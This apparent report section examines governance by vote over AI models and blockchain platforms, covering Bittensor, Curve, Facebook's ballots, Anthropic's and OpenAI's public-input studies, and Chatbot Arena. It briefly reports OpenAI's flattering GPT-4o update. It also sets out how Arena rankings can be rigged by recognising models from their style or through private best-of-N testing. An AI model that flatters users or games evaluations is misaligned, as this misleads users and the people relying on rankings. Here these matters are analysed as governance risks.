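1Hive also lets members challenge a proposal before jurors called keepers, who judge it against the DAO's covenant, a written statement of its values. 1Hive's *Dispute #7* describes a case from July 2022, when a member asked for 1,575 Honey, the DAO's currency, to reward past contributions. The amount was over the spending limit, so the member split it into five requests of 315. The first passed unchallenged, but another member challenged the second.

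The case went through five rulings and four appeals in 39 days. A single keeper voted in the first round and blocked the payment. Majorities in the next three rounds allowed it, but 71% voted to block it in the last round, when all keepers could vote. Supporters of the payment pointed out that the covenant didn't forbid splitting and that nobody had objected to it before. The keepers who blocked it did so mainly because they thought splitting defeated the purpose of conviction voting.

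The formula gives holders a strong incentive to split large requests into smaller ones. In the example, the largest holder could never pass a request for 15% of the fund, but could pass a request for 5% in five days, and then two more of the same size. A developer that set lower thresholds for minor updates would face the same problem, because someone could divide a major change to a behaviour specification into a series of small edits.

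After the dispute, 1Hive's members discussed raising the spending limit and revised the conviction settings. They also preferred a covenant based on values, which gives the keepers more discretion than a list of forbidden tactics would. The challenged request was proposal 110, so members had already used the system a good deal. Even so, the decisive safeguard was a jury's judgement, and only one juror took part at first.

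Other groups have chosen conviction voting without such a record to rely on. *Designing a Token Economy* (2026) explains that Currynomics, a token project, picked it as a comparatively simple way to make voters accountable and decided quadratic voting was not worth the added complexity. The paper also warns that weighting votes by time often slows decisions.

### Takeovers of AI projects on Bittensor

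Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for running AI services, uses conviction to decide who owns each service. Each service runs on its own subnet, which has a token called alpha and an owner who receives 18% of the new tokens the subnet pays out. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) opened ownership to challenge in July 2026. Holders lock alpha to support a candidate, whose conviction reaches about 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days.

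At first, a subnet more than a year old could change owners once the candidates' combined conviction passed 10% of the outstanding alpha. The candidate with the most conviction then became the owner, even if unrelated holders had supplied much of the total. A later accounting change accidentally made takeovers cheaper. Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) calculated the cost of a takeover for 88 subnets before and after the network corrected the error on 14 August.

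| Rule | Median cost (TAO) | Subnets costing under 1,000 TAO |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 10% in total | 2,182 | 13 |
| After the accounting change | 1,765 | 23 |
| From 14 August, 18% for one candidate | 3,915 | 5 |

*Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (The Block, 2026) reported an April price of about $262 for TAO, the network's main currency. At that price, the new median would be around $1 million. On 21 subnets, the built-in market couldn't supply enough alpha for a takeover at any price.

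Having to wait also puts challengers at a disadvantage. A challenger must publicly lock about 28.5% of the eligible alpha to pass 18% after 43 days. The owner's locks count in full immediately, so an owner with enough money can wait until the challenge is nearly ready and then outbid it. This protects owners from raids, but it also makes bad owners harder to replace.

In August, the existing owner led on every subnet old enough to change hands. This doesn't show that the rule deters attackers, because conviction had decided ownership only since July. Owners were also preparing for challenges. TAO Daily's *Conviction Upgrade Goes Live* asked nine owners about the change, and most were locking tokens.

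The network can rewrite the rule through a software upgrade, as it did in August. In April, Covenant AI, a major subnet developer, left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of "decentralization theatre". Steeves denied abusing any special power but, according to The Block, didn't respond to Dare's claim that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades. If the claim is true, that control matters more than any amount of locked alpha, because an upgrade can change the rule itself.

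### Lock-up voting at Polkadot and Curve

Polkadot, a network that connects blockchains, uses the name conviction voting for a different system. Voters choose how long to lock their tokens, and a longer lock immediately gives them more votes. An unlocked token carries 0.1 votes, and a 7-day lock raises this to 1. Each further vote doubles the lock, up to 6 votes for 224 days. *Locking periods after Polkadot runtime 1,000,000* describes a plan to quadruple these periods, to a maximum of 896 days, and wallet guides differ on which scale applies now. Only voters on the winning side have to keep their tokens locked after the vote, so they bear the consequences of the decision they supported.

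A lock stops an attacker from selling before the price falls, but a longer lock also gives each token more votes, so the attacker can put fewer tokens at risk. If everyone in the example electorate locked for 7 days, they would have 620,000 votes. An outsider would need 620,000 tokens to match them with a 7-day lock, but only about 103,000 with a 224-day lock. If the attack then cut the token's price by 20%, the outsider would lose about $21,000 with the longer lock instead of $124,000.

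The currency exchange Curve lets holders lock tokens for up to four years. A four-year lock gives one vote per token, and the vote shrinks steadily until the lock ends. Someone who locks 1,000 tokens for four years starts with the same number of votes as someone who locks 4,000 for one year. Curve pays people to lock, and *Voter Behavior in Blockchain Governance* (Deng, Katara and colleagues) found that holders had locked 65% of circulating tokens and voted with 38% of those on average. That is about a quarter of all circulating tokens, a high turnout for a DAO.

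Convex, the intermediary that locks Curve tokens for its customers, held 53% of Curve's votes by September 2025, up from the just over 41% that Unchained once reported. Blockworks' *Token Transparency Convex Finance* (2026) explains that the people who direct these votes hold Convex's own token and have to lock it for only 16 weeks, a thirteenth of Curve's longest lock.

Any three of five keyholders can cast all these votes. They are supposed to follow the ballots of Convex's token holders, but no software forces them to. One keyholder runs Votium, a marketplace where those token holders sell their votes. A Convex voting notice from February 2026, listed by Alea Research (2026), directed voters to Votium for "possible voting incentives". Curve's locks were supposed to give power to people with a long-term stake, but every two weeks a buyer can rent part of a bloc that holds more than half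 the votes.

### Do long locks favour the rich?

Critics argue that lock-ups favor rich holders, who both have more tokens and can do without the money for longer. Someone who may need their savings to pay rent next month can't safely lock them up for four years.

Curve's first weeks support this. In August 2020, its founder, Michael Egorov, locked enough tokens to hold 71% of the votes, when holders had locked only 6.7% of the circulating supply (The Block, *The founder of Curve now controls 71% of the protocol's voting power*, 2020). Egorov said he did this to prevent another project, Yearn Finance, from dominating Curve, according to FXStreet. Even if so, one person decided who could dominate. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) warns that weighting votes by time offers little protection in a young DAO, where nobody has held tokens for long, and can give established holders too much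 influence at newcomers' expense in older ones.

But the richest holders don't usually choose the longest locks. On Polkadot, Deng and colleagues found that about 93% of the top 1% of holders locked for 14 days or less, while around 30% of the smallest holders chose eight weeks. Large holders on Curve also leaned slightly towards shorter locks. The Polkadot data come from an older version of its voting system, which may have used the longer scale, so "14 days" could mean 56, but the pattern would be the same.

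Large holders probably choose short locks because they can win without long ones. If all 2,000 active small holders in the example locked for 224 days, they would have 120,000 votes. The largest holder would have 300,000 with a 7-day lock and could extend it whenever a vote looked close. Long locks therefore help small holders narrow the gap only if the largest holder doesn't extend its own.

### Two model updates

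A model update has no price, so a developer would have to set the threshold another way. In the example electorate, a threshold of 31% of maximum conviction, or 3.1 million, would prevent the largest holder from ever passing an update alone. The next two cases apply this threshold, again with a = 0.9.

Suppose someone proposes a new section of the behaviour specification on medical advice. The ten middle holders and the 2,000 active small ones support it from the start, and it passes on day 33. This gives doctors and patients' groups a month to read the text and object, and nobody can rush it through on the last night. The delay suits a decision like this. However, *Hybrid-DAOs* (2024) points out that voters may hesitate to change their votes because they would lose the influence they had built up, which would be a drawback if new safety tests came out in week three.

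The bigger problem is that the revision would pass with the support of only 32% of the tokens, even if every other holder opposed it. A minority that wins a small grant leaves most of the fund for others, but everyone has to use the same behaviour specification. Emmett presents the method as a way to allocate money and doesn't claim that it suits every decision. A developer could subtract opponents' tokens from supporters' tokens, but then the largest holder could block the revision alone, because its 300,000 tokens would reduce the 320,000 in favour to 20,000.

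Suppose an update encourages users to stop taking their medication, and someone proposes withdrawing it. If the holders of all 620,000 active tokens back the withdrawal immediately, it passes on day 7. If the largest holder stays out, it passes on day 33. Even if the holders of every token in the DAO backed it, the harmful model would stay in use until day 4.

OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days without needing a vote. A developer could make withdrawals faster by lowering a to 0.5, which would cut the 33 days to five. But an outsider with borrowed tokens could then also act faster, for example to take a competitor's model offline. It would be safer to give someone emergency powers to withdraw an update and let a slower vote decide whether it should return.

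## What happened when people were asked to vote on platform rules or AI behaviour?

Every voting rule described so far needs someone or something to carry out the result. In a DAO, software can do this, but a company's users depend on the company to do it. Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook put three sets of new rules to a vote of all its users. It adopted all three, although nearly nine in ten voters opposed the second and third. AI developers have mostly asked people for their opinions, often in groups of about a thousand, and made the decisions themselves.

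### Facebook's 30% rule

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and users protested because the new wording seemed to give the company lasting rights over anything they posted. Facebook restored the old terms and promised a vote on their replacement. Each active user would have one vote. The result would bind the company if 30% of active users voted and would otherwise be advisory.

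Facebook's first vote, in April 2009, was a choice between its old governing documents and new ones. The two sets overlapped so much that the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) estimated it took an hour to work out what the vote was about. Facebook needed 60 million votes for a binding result and got just over 600,000. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports that the company planned to adopt the new terms anyway and would consider lowering the threshold, but it was still 30% three years later.

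| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | About 200 million | Over 900 million | Over 1 billion |
| Votes cast | Over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout (% of users) | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Result | About 75% for the new rules | 87% for the old rules | 88% for the old rules |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| Rules Facebook adopted | New | New | New |

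The June 2012 figures come from the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. In the December ballot, Facebook proposed to end users' right to vote on its policies and to share data with companies it owned, which by then included Instagram. Users had a week to vote, and ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) gives the result as 589,141 to 79,731 for keeping the old rules. The vote needed about 450 times the turnout to bind the company.

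Most voters disagreed with Facebook in 2012, but their vote changed nothing because the result was binding only if turnout reached 30%, and turnout was far lower. Turnout was also far below 30% in 2009, but Facebook waived the threshold that year because voters had agreed with it. An AI developer with a similar rule could hold votes for years without having to accept a result it disliked.

ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* quotes researchers who called Facebook's 2009 vote "democracy theatre", designed to ward off criticism. In 2012, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*.

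Facebook still had a reasonable argument for not treating the 2012 results as the will of its users. Only people who noticed the ballot and cared enough to take part had voted, and opponents of a change tend to care more than people who don't mind it. False accounts were also a risk. Facebook estimated in a 2012 filing that about 83 million of its accounts were duplicates or otherwise false, and about 510,000 extra votes would have reversed the December result. Nobody has shown that false accounts affected the vote, but a lower turnout threshold would have made them a greater risk. Even a 1% threshold would have required 15 times as many voters as took part in December.

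Written comments had a little more effect than votes. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Facebook's announcement of the final result, Schrage (2012) says that users' comments and the company's talks with regulators led to clearer wording on data sharing and privacy controls.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Organisers can avoid the problem of self-selected voters by choosing a representative sample. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to see what constitution the public would write for an AI model (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

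A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but it had no data on race. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in trial runs without this filter had posted confused or irrelevant statements. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT that March, so the filter probably excluded about half the public or more.

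1. Examples. The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution.
2. Voting. Participants chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass" for each statement they saw. After 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.
3. Moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.
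4. Scoring. Software divided the participants into two opinion groups based on how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by its support in both.
5. Drafting. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as training instructions.

The score for each statement was

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

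Suppose group A has 650 people, who all agree with a statement, and group B has 350, half of whom agree. Overall support is 82.5%, but the score is only 0.5. If 86% of each group agreed, the score would be 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution. This scoring prevented a large group from imposing its views on a smaller one. The researchers chose the cut-off mainly for technical rather than democratic reasons. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that training would be more likely to work.

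A rule like this could be vulnerable to an organised minority. Because the software groups people by how they vote, a few hundred people who voted alike might form their own group, and could then block any statement by opposing it. The participants in 2023 had little chance to organise because a survey company had recruited them individually, but an open vote on a frontier model would make organising easier.

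The rule also excluded the hardest questions. The two groups disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the constitution included neither view. Huang and colleagues also left it to the model, rather than the public, to decide which principle should take priority when two conflict.

Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public constitution matched Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on it did as well as the other at language and maths and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other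 model refused to answer.

The safety results are less clear. The 2023 account reported no significant difference in how harmless people found the two models. Huang and colleagues later reported a 22-point lead for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, which was only just statistically significant. With that lead, people would prefer that model in about 53% of comparisons. However, the paper's results table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding.

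The experiment didn't bind Anthropic, but when the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle on disability rights taken from this research. This is a rare case of a public vote leading to a change in a leading AI model, although Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments on its next constitution, published in January 2026, but its announcement doesn't mention a public vote. The new document replaces the list of short principles with long explanations of how Claude should behave and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Willison (2026) counted fifteen outside reviewers in the acknowledgements, two of them Catholic clergy.

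In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) points out that the new constitution never mentions the 2023 experiment, although the experiment had shown that the public would write something different. Abiri also claims that the document uses none of the experiment's lessons, which is harder to judge. Under the new constitution, for instance, Claude should be even-handed on political questions. This was one of the public's main concerns in 2023, but Anthropic may have reached the same view independently.

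Anthropic still asks the public about AI. In late 2025 it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, of whom 64% feared job losses and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes (Anthropic, 2026). But the questions were about AI in general, and respondents did not vote on Claude's rules.

### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI has asked the public about its existing behaviour specification rather than inviting people to write a new one. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some of the changes to the specification that February. OpenAI published a fuller study in August, in *Collective alignment* (2025).

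About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person read between five and twenty questions that a user might ask a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their ranking. They didn't vote on the text of the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the questions, and AI models wrote the answers.

An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. This probably overstates how far the public agrees with OpenAI's rules. The AI model had learned from data on human preferences, so its rankings might have matched participants' even where the Model Spec was vague. If OpenAI measured agreement by comparing pairs of answers, random rankings would have agreed half the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic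 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI's researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) report the same outcomes for the main proposals.

| What participants favoured | OpenAI's decision |
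|---|---|
| Clearer rules on persuasive political content for a broad audience | Adopted |
| More political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined, because of the risk of mass targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred until it had better safeguards |

The first change clarified an existing rule. The Model Spec already allowed general political persuasion that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The revision specifies that such content must be for a broad or unspecified audience, and that the rule is the same for every politician, party and topic. OpenAI adopted this clarification but declined or postponed the two requests that would have let its models do more.

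OpenAI had a good reason to be careful about tailored political content. Participants judged one answer at a time, and a message tailored to one voter may look harmless. They didn't have to consider a campaign that sends a different message to each of a million voters. But judging answers one at a time also weakens the results that OpenAI accepted. In addition, OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so it doesn't know whether they would have approved them.

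In January 2026 OpenAI released more of the study's data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria, many written by participants, for judging answers to 986 questions. Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. The researchers also produced a shorter version with no more than four compatible criteria per question. They warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

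To test the criteria, the researchers used them to score new answers and asked 982 people to rank the same answers. The scores matched the group's overall ranking for about three-quarters of pairs of answers, but matched an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time.

OpenAI staff still make the final decision on changes to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from different departments approves it. Public feedback is one of several things they consider.

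### Meta's community forums

Facebook's owner, Meta, has replaced votes of all users with much smaller discussions called community forums, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps to run. Meta says the participants are a representative sample of the chosen countries. They read background material, discuss it online in groups of eight to ten with an AI moderator, and put questions to experts. They answer a survey before and after, so the organisers can see whether their views have changed.

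Meta's first community forum on generative AI, in October 2023, brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Participants considered what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with users. This format gives people more time to think than a Facebook ballot did, and the sample makes it hard for an organised group to take over.

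A year later, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how AI agents should personalise their services. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, and agents that respond to emotional cues.

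Meta held two more forums in November 2025. For one, it worked with Microsoft, PayPal and other companies to ask 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that participants were wary of using agents for high-risk medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if a person had to give final approval. The other forum was about AI glasses, and its topics included who should decide on their use in different places (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

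None of these forums could bind Meta. After the 2024 forum, the company promised to publish more about how it used the results. As of March 2026, its overview of all the forums listed one product change, an automatic muting tool for its virtual worlds, which came from a 2022 forum on harassment. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* lists findings but no change to a model. Meta points out that its forums often address long-term questions, so the effects may take time to appear.

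The choice of question also limits what a forum can achieve. Participants asked how agents should provide personalised experiences have little room to answer that agents shouldn't. Meta later described the results as broad public support for personalised AI, which it was already planning to build. Because Meta had set the agenda, the discussion could favour the company without outsiders capturing it.

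### GPT-4o and the votes users cast without a ballot

Users also influence AI models through ratings, complaints and their choice of model. These signals can act like votes, but the developer decides how much each one counts, and users may not know they are voting.

OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o because users had liked it in trials, although some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. It later withdrew the update because of public complaints and called the release the wrong decision. People tend to enjoy praise in a single answer, so a model could earn thousands of favourable ratings even if nobody would choose it after using it for a month.

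The protests that brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in August 2025 worked even faster. Some users had grown attached to the model, and Sam Altman gave way within about a day, announcing that OpenAI would watch how many people used it. Nobody counted supporters and opponents. An intense minority was enough to reverse the decision, as it can be under quadratic voting, although these users gave up nothing for their extra influence.

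In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good the next month, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. This figure is a poor measure of support because it appears to count free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, as people who chose not to use it. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% could still mean hundreds of thousands of people.

### Can developers game Chatbot Arena?

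Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, publicly ranks AI models by users' votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site has collected millions of votes, and developers advertise their models' ranks. The ranking doesn't bind anyone, but it gives developers a strong reason to build models that win these votes.

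Each model has a score, R. The chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A model 20 points ahead should win about 53% of its contests, so a small advantage can change the rankings near the top.

One way to gain an advantage is to cast false votes. Models' names are hidden until after the vote, but an attacker can often recognise a model from its style. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that attackers could identify which model wrote an answer more than 95% of the time, and could change the ranking with about 1,000 votes. The researchers tested this on an offline copy of the site and worked with its operators on defences. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) needed only hundreds of votes in simulations. They also rigged votes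 in contests that didn't include the model they were promoting, because lowering a rival's score can improve that model's ranking.

Large developers can legally improve their leaderboard position. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

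Luck alone can make entering many versions of a model worthwhile. If a developer enters 27 identical models and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so the developer can also learn which style voters like most. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for conversation took second place on the Arena. Meta's public version later ranked around 32nd.

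Votes are also useful as training data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had together received about 30%. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. They argued that any developer could submit models for testing, and that it wasn't unfair for some to submit more than others. But a small developer can't afford to train 27 versions of a large model, so equal rules still favour the largest companies, even when no votes are false.

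### Who decides at Bittensor?

Blockchain-based AI networks come closest to the original idea of stakeholders voting on AI, and Bittensor is among the largest. Its members can compete for ownership of individual AI services, as the previous section described, but decisions about the network's own software are more centralised.

In June 2026, Taostats' *Governance* (2026) described a plan to move these decisions from a team at the Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor, to a process on the blockchain. The code was still unfinished on 11 June. The plan has four steps:

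1. One of 20 appointed community members submits a change.
2. A three-member body called the Triumvirate has seven days to consider it. Two votes in favour send it forward, and otherwise it lapses.
3. Up to 32 large stakeholders review it for 48 hours. They are the owners of the 16 top subnets and the 16 top validators, who check and score the network's AI services. Anyone on both lists counts once.
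4. The change takes effect immediately if 75% of reviewers approve and fails if 51% vote against. If neither happens within 48 hours, it takes effect anyway.

Of the 32 reviewers, each with one vote, 24 could pass a change at once and 17 could stop it. If 16 opposed it and the other 16 did nothing, it would pass. If all 32 missed the vote, the proposer and two members of the Triumvirate would have changed the network alone. In most DAOs a proposal fails when too few people vote, but here low turnout would help it pass. Approval by default lets the network fix urgent faults quickly, but it also lets a change pass because reviewers overlooked it for 48 hours. Ordinary token holders could influence the outcome only indirectly, by moving their stake to a different validator or subnet.

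The reviewers would represent concentrated stakes. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied 64 subnets and found that stake and rewards were both considerably concentrated. Rewards depended far more on stake than on the quality of the work. They propose capping the stake that counts at the 88th percentile, so that an attacker would need more allies to gain a majority. Both work at FLock.io, another blockchain AI project, but their data come from Bittensor's public records.

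Who sits on the Triumvirate matters even more, since nothing reaches the reviewers without two of its votes. Control of the existing three-person group was already in dispute when Covenant AI left the network in April. The June plan would give large stakeholders a chance to block a change, but only for two days.

### Have token holders ever voted on a model's weights?

No frontier developer has let token holders approve or reject a model's weights, and there is no well-documented case of a smaller project doing so for a general-purpose model. Several projects have done part of this.

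Bittensor's validators score the output of AI services, and these scores determine how much each service earns. The network caps each score at the highest level supported by validators with at least half the stake. If validators with 60% of the stake give a service 10 out of 100 and the rest give it 90, the 90 counts as only 10. Bittensor calls these scores "weights", but they are unrelated to the weights inside a model. Large stakeholders can therefore decide which models make money without deciding how developers train them.

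AI Protocol, a project for creating AI characters, lets holders of its ALI token vote on what the characters may do. Holders adopted a constitution and removed characters that broke it, which is similar to retiring a model, although the vote did not change the underlying model weights. On 8 and 9 January 2026, they voted on who could make proposals. AI Protocol's *Phase 3 of Progressive Decentralization* records 14.29 million tokens in favour and none against. The proposal, which described the change as "full decentralization", let anyone with at least 10 million tokens submit proposals, a threshold equal to 70% of the tokens cast in that vote.

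Botto is an AI artist that a DAO has governed since 2021. It generates images, token holders vote for their favourites, and the DAO auctions a winner. The votes also influence the images Botto makes next, so token holders are changing how an AI behaves. But they are choosing pictures to sell, so they share an interest in the sale price, and a bad choice does little harm to anyone outside the DAO.

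## Can split chambers, vetoes and random selection protect a vote?

In most DAOs, whoever wins a single vote controls the decision. Some organisations try to prevent this by giving another group a veto, delaying when decisions take effect, or choosing decision-makers by lot. These defences make a sudden takeover harder, but most of them also give power to a small group that an attacker can try to capture instead.

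### Who could block an Optimism upgrade

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, divided its voters into two houses. Votes in the Token House are weighted by OP token holdings, while the Citizens' House gave each member one vote. In July 2025 the Token House still approved software upgrades, and the Citizens' House then had a week to veto them, according to Optimism's *Special Voting Cycle Roundup #39b*.

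Optimism reorganised this system the same summer. Its aim was to reduce "platform risk", the danger that a platform changes against the interests of people who depend on it, as Cuesta Cañada (2025), in *Governance in Season 8*, explains. Users of an AI model face the same danger. The new Citizens' House had three groups:

- Users: up to 1,000 people who had used the network enough and had passed an identity check such as World's.
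- Apps: at least 100 services, which qualified by how heavily people used them.
- Chains: at least 15 blockchains built on Optimism's software, which qualified by how much revenue they shared with it.

Anyone could check these criteria, so it was hard for Optimism to fill the house with allies. But apps and chains qualified by their size, and the house had no seats for people who were affected by the network but didn't use it.

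From August 2025, an Optimism Collective upgrade first needed approval from the Developer Advisory Board, a panel of technical experts. Voters then had one week to block it. The Collective's *Operating Manual v1.0.1* divided voters into four groups (token holders, users, apps and chains), none of which could veto an upgrade alone. For two groups to block an upgrade, 17% of the eligible votes in each had to be against it. The threshold fell to 14% for three groups and 11% for all four. A vetoed upgrade could return after a week of discussion, and two groups would then need 23% each to block it again.

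With the minimum of 15 chains and 100 apps, three chains and 17 apps could have blocked an upgrade that every user and token holder wanted. Those 20 organisations couldn't have passed an upgrade of their own, which limits the damage they could do. But a veto can be harmful if the update fixes a problem. Under a similar rule, 20 companies that build products on an AI model could block a safeguard that would cost them money.

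### Six upgrades without a veto

Agora, the company behind Optimism's voting website, lists six upgrades that went through this process. Voters blocked none of them, and the highest recorded opposition was 3.57%.

This could mean that the upgrades were good or that few people were watching. One of the six prepared the network for a change to Ethereum that would otherwise have halted Optimism's chains or badly distorted their fees, according to Goverland, a website that tracks DAO votes. Voters had little reason to object to it.

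A more political upgrade, in November 2025, gave administrative control of the voting software to the Security Council, a small group that carries out upgrades and can act in emergencies. The Optimism Foundation's *Governor Upgrade Proposal* (2025) shows opposition from 0.9% of users, 0.7% of delegates' votes, and no apps or chains. There were at most 1,000 users, so no more than nine objected.

Optimism also had a 26-member Anticapture Commission to watch for narrow interests taking over votes. It checked six upgrade votes in one season and raised no concerns, but nobody knows whether it deterred anyone. L2BEAT's *Governance Review 55* found that a small core of members did most of the work. Token holders later dissolved the commission by 53 million votes to about 9,500.

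### How Optimism lost its second house

In 2026 the Optimism Foundation, which administers the system, paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. The foundation's *Governance Update #12* gives two main reasons. Participation was "low and decreasing", and chains could now protect themselves in other ways, such as running their own software and declining upgrades. The second reason wouldn't apply to a closed AI model, whose users can't run their own copy.

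The Foundation announced the pause as a decision it had already made. Token holders then voted on the related rule changes, but users, apps and chains had no separate vote. Facebook at least asked its users before it ended their right to vote, though it ignored their answer.

Optimism next abolished its expert board. Its *Guide to Season 9* had called the board a critical part of the upgrade process and planned no change to it. Optimism Foundation's *Council Dissolution Proposal* later argued that the board slowed engineers down and that AI could now explain upgrades to delegates who lacked technical knowledge. More than 99% of votes favoured the proposal. L2BEAT, a research group that votes as a delegate, worried that power was becoming centralised again but abstained because it thought the board couldn't work without the Foundation's cooperation.

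Token holders can still veto an upgrade if 20% of eligible votes oppose it, though Agora's list shows no opposition to any upgrade since. They also voted, by 17.97 million to 10.93 million, to turn tokens set aside for users into a "Strategic Ecosystem Fund". The Citizens' House might not have had a say in that decision, because the old rules gave token holders sole control over some treasury decisions. But the vote shows why users might want a house of their own. The Citizens' House lasted only as long as the Optimism Foundation supported it.

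### When delays and guardians help

A timelock gives people time to react after a vote. Compound's two-day delay before Proposal 289 took effect gave both sides time to negotiate, and the group behind the proposal gave up its claim to $24 million. At Term Finance, by contrast, the attacker first cancelled the seven-day timelock. A change to the timelock therefore needs to wait as long as any other decision.

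Delays can also prolong an emergency. In September 2021 Compound's voters approved an upgrade with a fault that paid some users far too many tokens. Nobody could stop the payments immediately, and a correction had to go through a seven-day voting process. The amount at risk rose from roughly $80 million to about $150 million while Compound waited.

Many DAOs therefore appoint a guardian, a person or small group that can cancel a decision or pause the system. A security council usually has wider powers and can change the software if enough of its members sign. Madhwal and colleagues treat emergency authority as a separate layer of power, because counting votes doesn't show who can override the result.

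Curve's nine-member emergency group used this power in November 2021. A project called Mochi had created its own digital currency, used it to buy tokens that controlled Curve votes, and stood to direct more of Curve's rewards to itself. The same emergency group decided that Mochi's purchases were a governance attack and cut off the rewards. This probably protected other holders, but it also overrode votes that were valid under Curve's rules.

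Optimism's case was less controversial. Its token holders had approved a system that let anyone challenge false claims about transactions on the network. In August 2024, after audits found flaws, the people with emergency powers over the network switched to a backup that only approved parties could use. Voters then approved a repair by 47 million votes to about 5,000. The emergency decision temporarily restored a safer arrangement and left the permanent decision to the voters, which seems a good model for withdrawing an AI update.

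### Who guards the guardians?

Attackers can steal guardians' keys instead of persuading them. In October 2024 hackers infected the computers of several people who controlled Radiant Capital, a lending platform. Radiant required only three of eleven signatures, and the hackers took about $50 million.

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but can also make it harder for the council to act in an emergency. If a council has 13 members and needs ten signatures, an attacker must control ten members to force a decision through, but any four can block an emergency fix if they refuse to sign or are asleep.

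Elections alone don't solve this problem. Two of Optimism's elections for Security Council lead had only one candidate. Buyers can also rent votes, as one did in Arbitrum's 2025 committee election. In November 2026 Optimism's delegates were considering a plan to let the lead propose the council's members, subject to a token holder veto. Agora showed 10.21 million votes for the plan and 4.58 million against. If delegates use that veto as rarely as they have vetoed upgrades, the lead will in practice choose the council.

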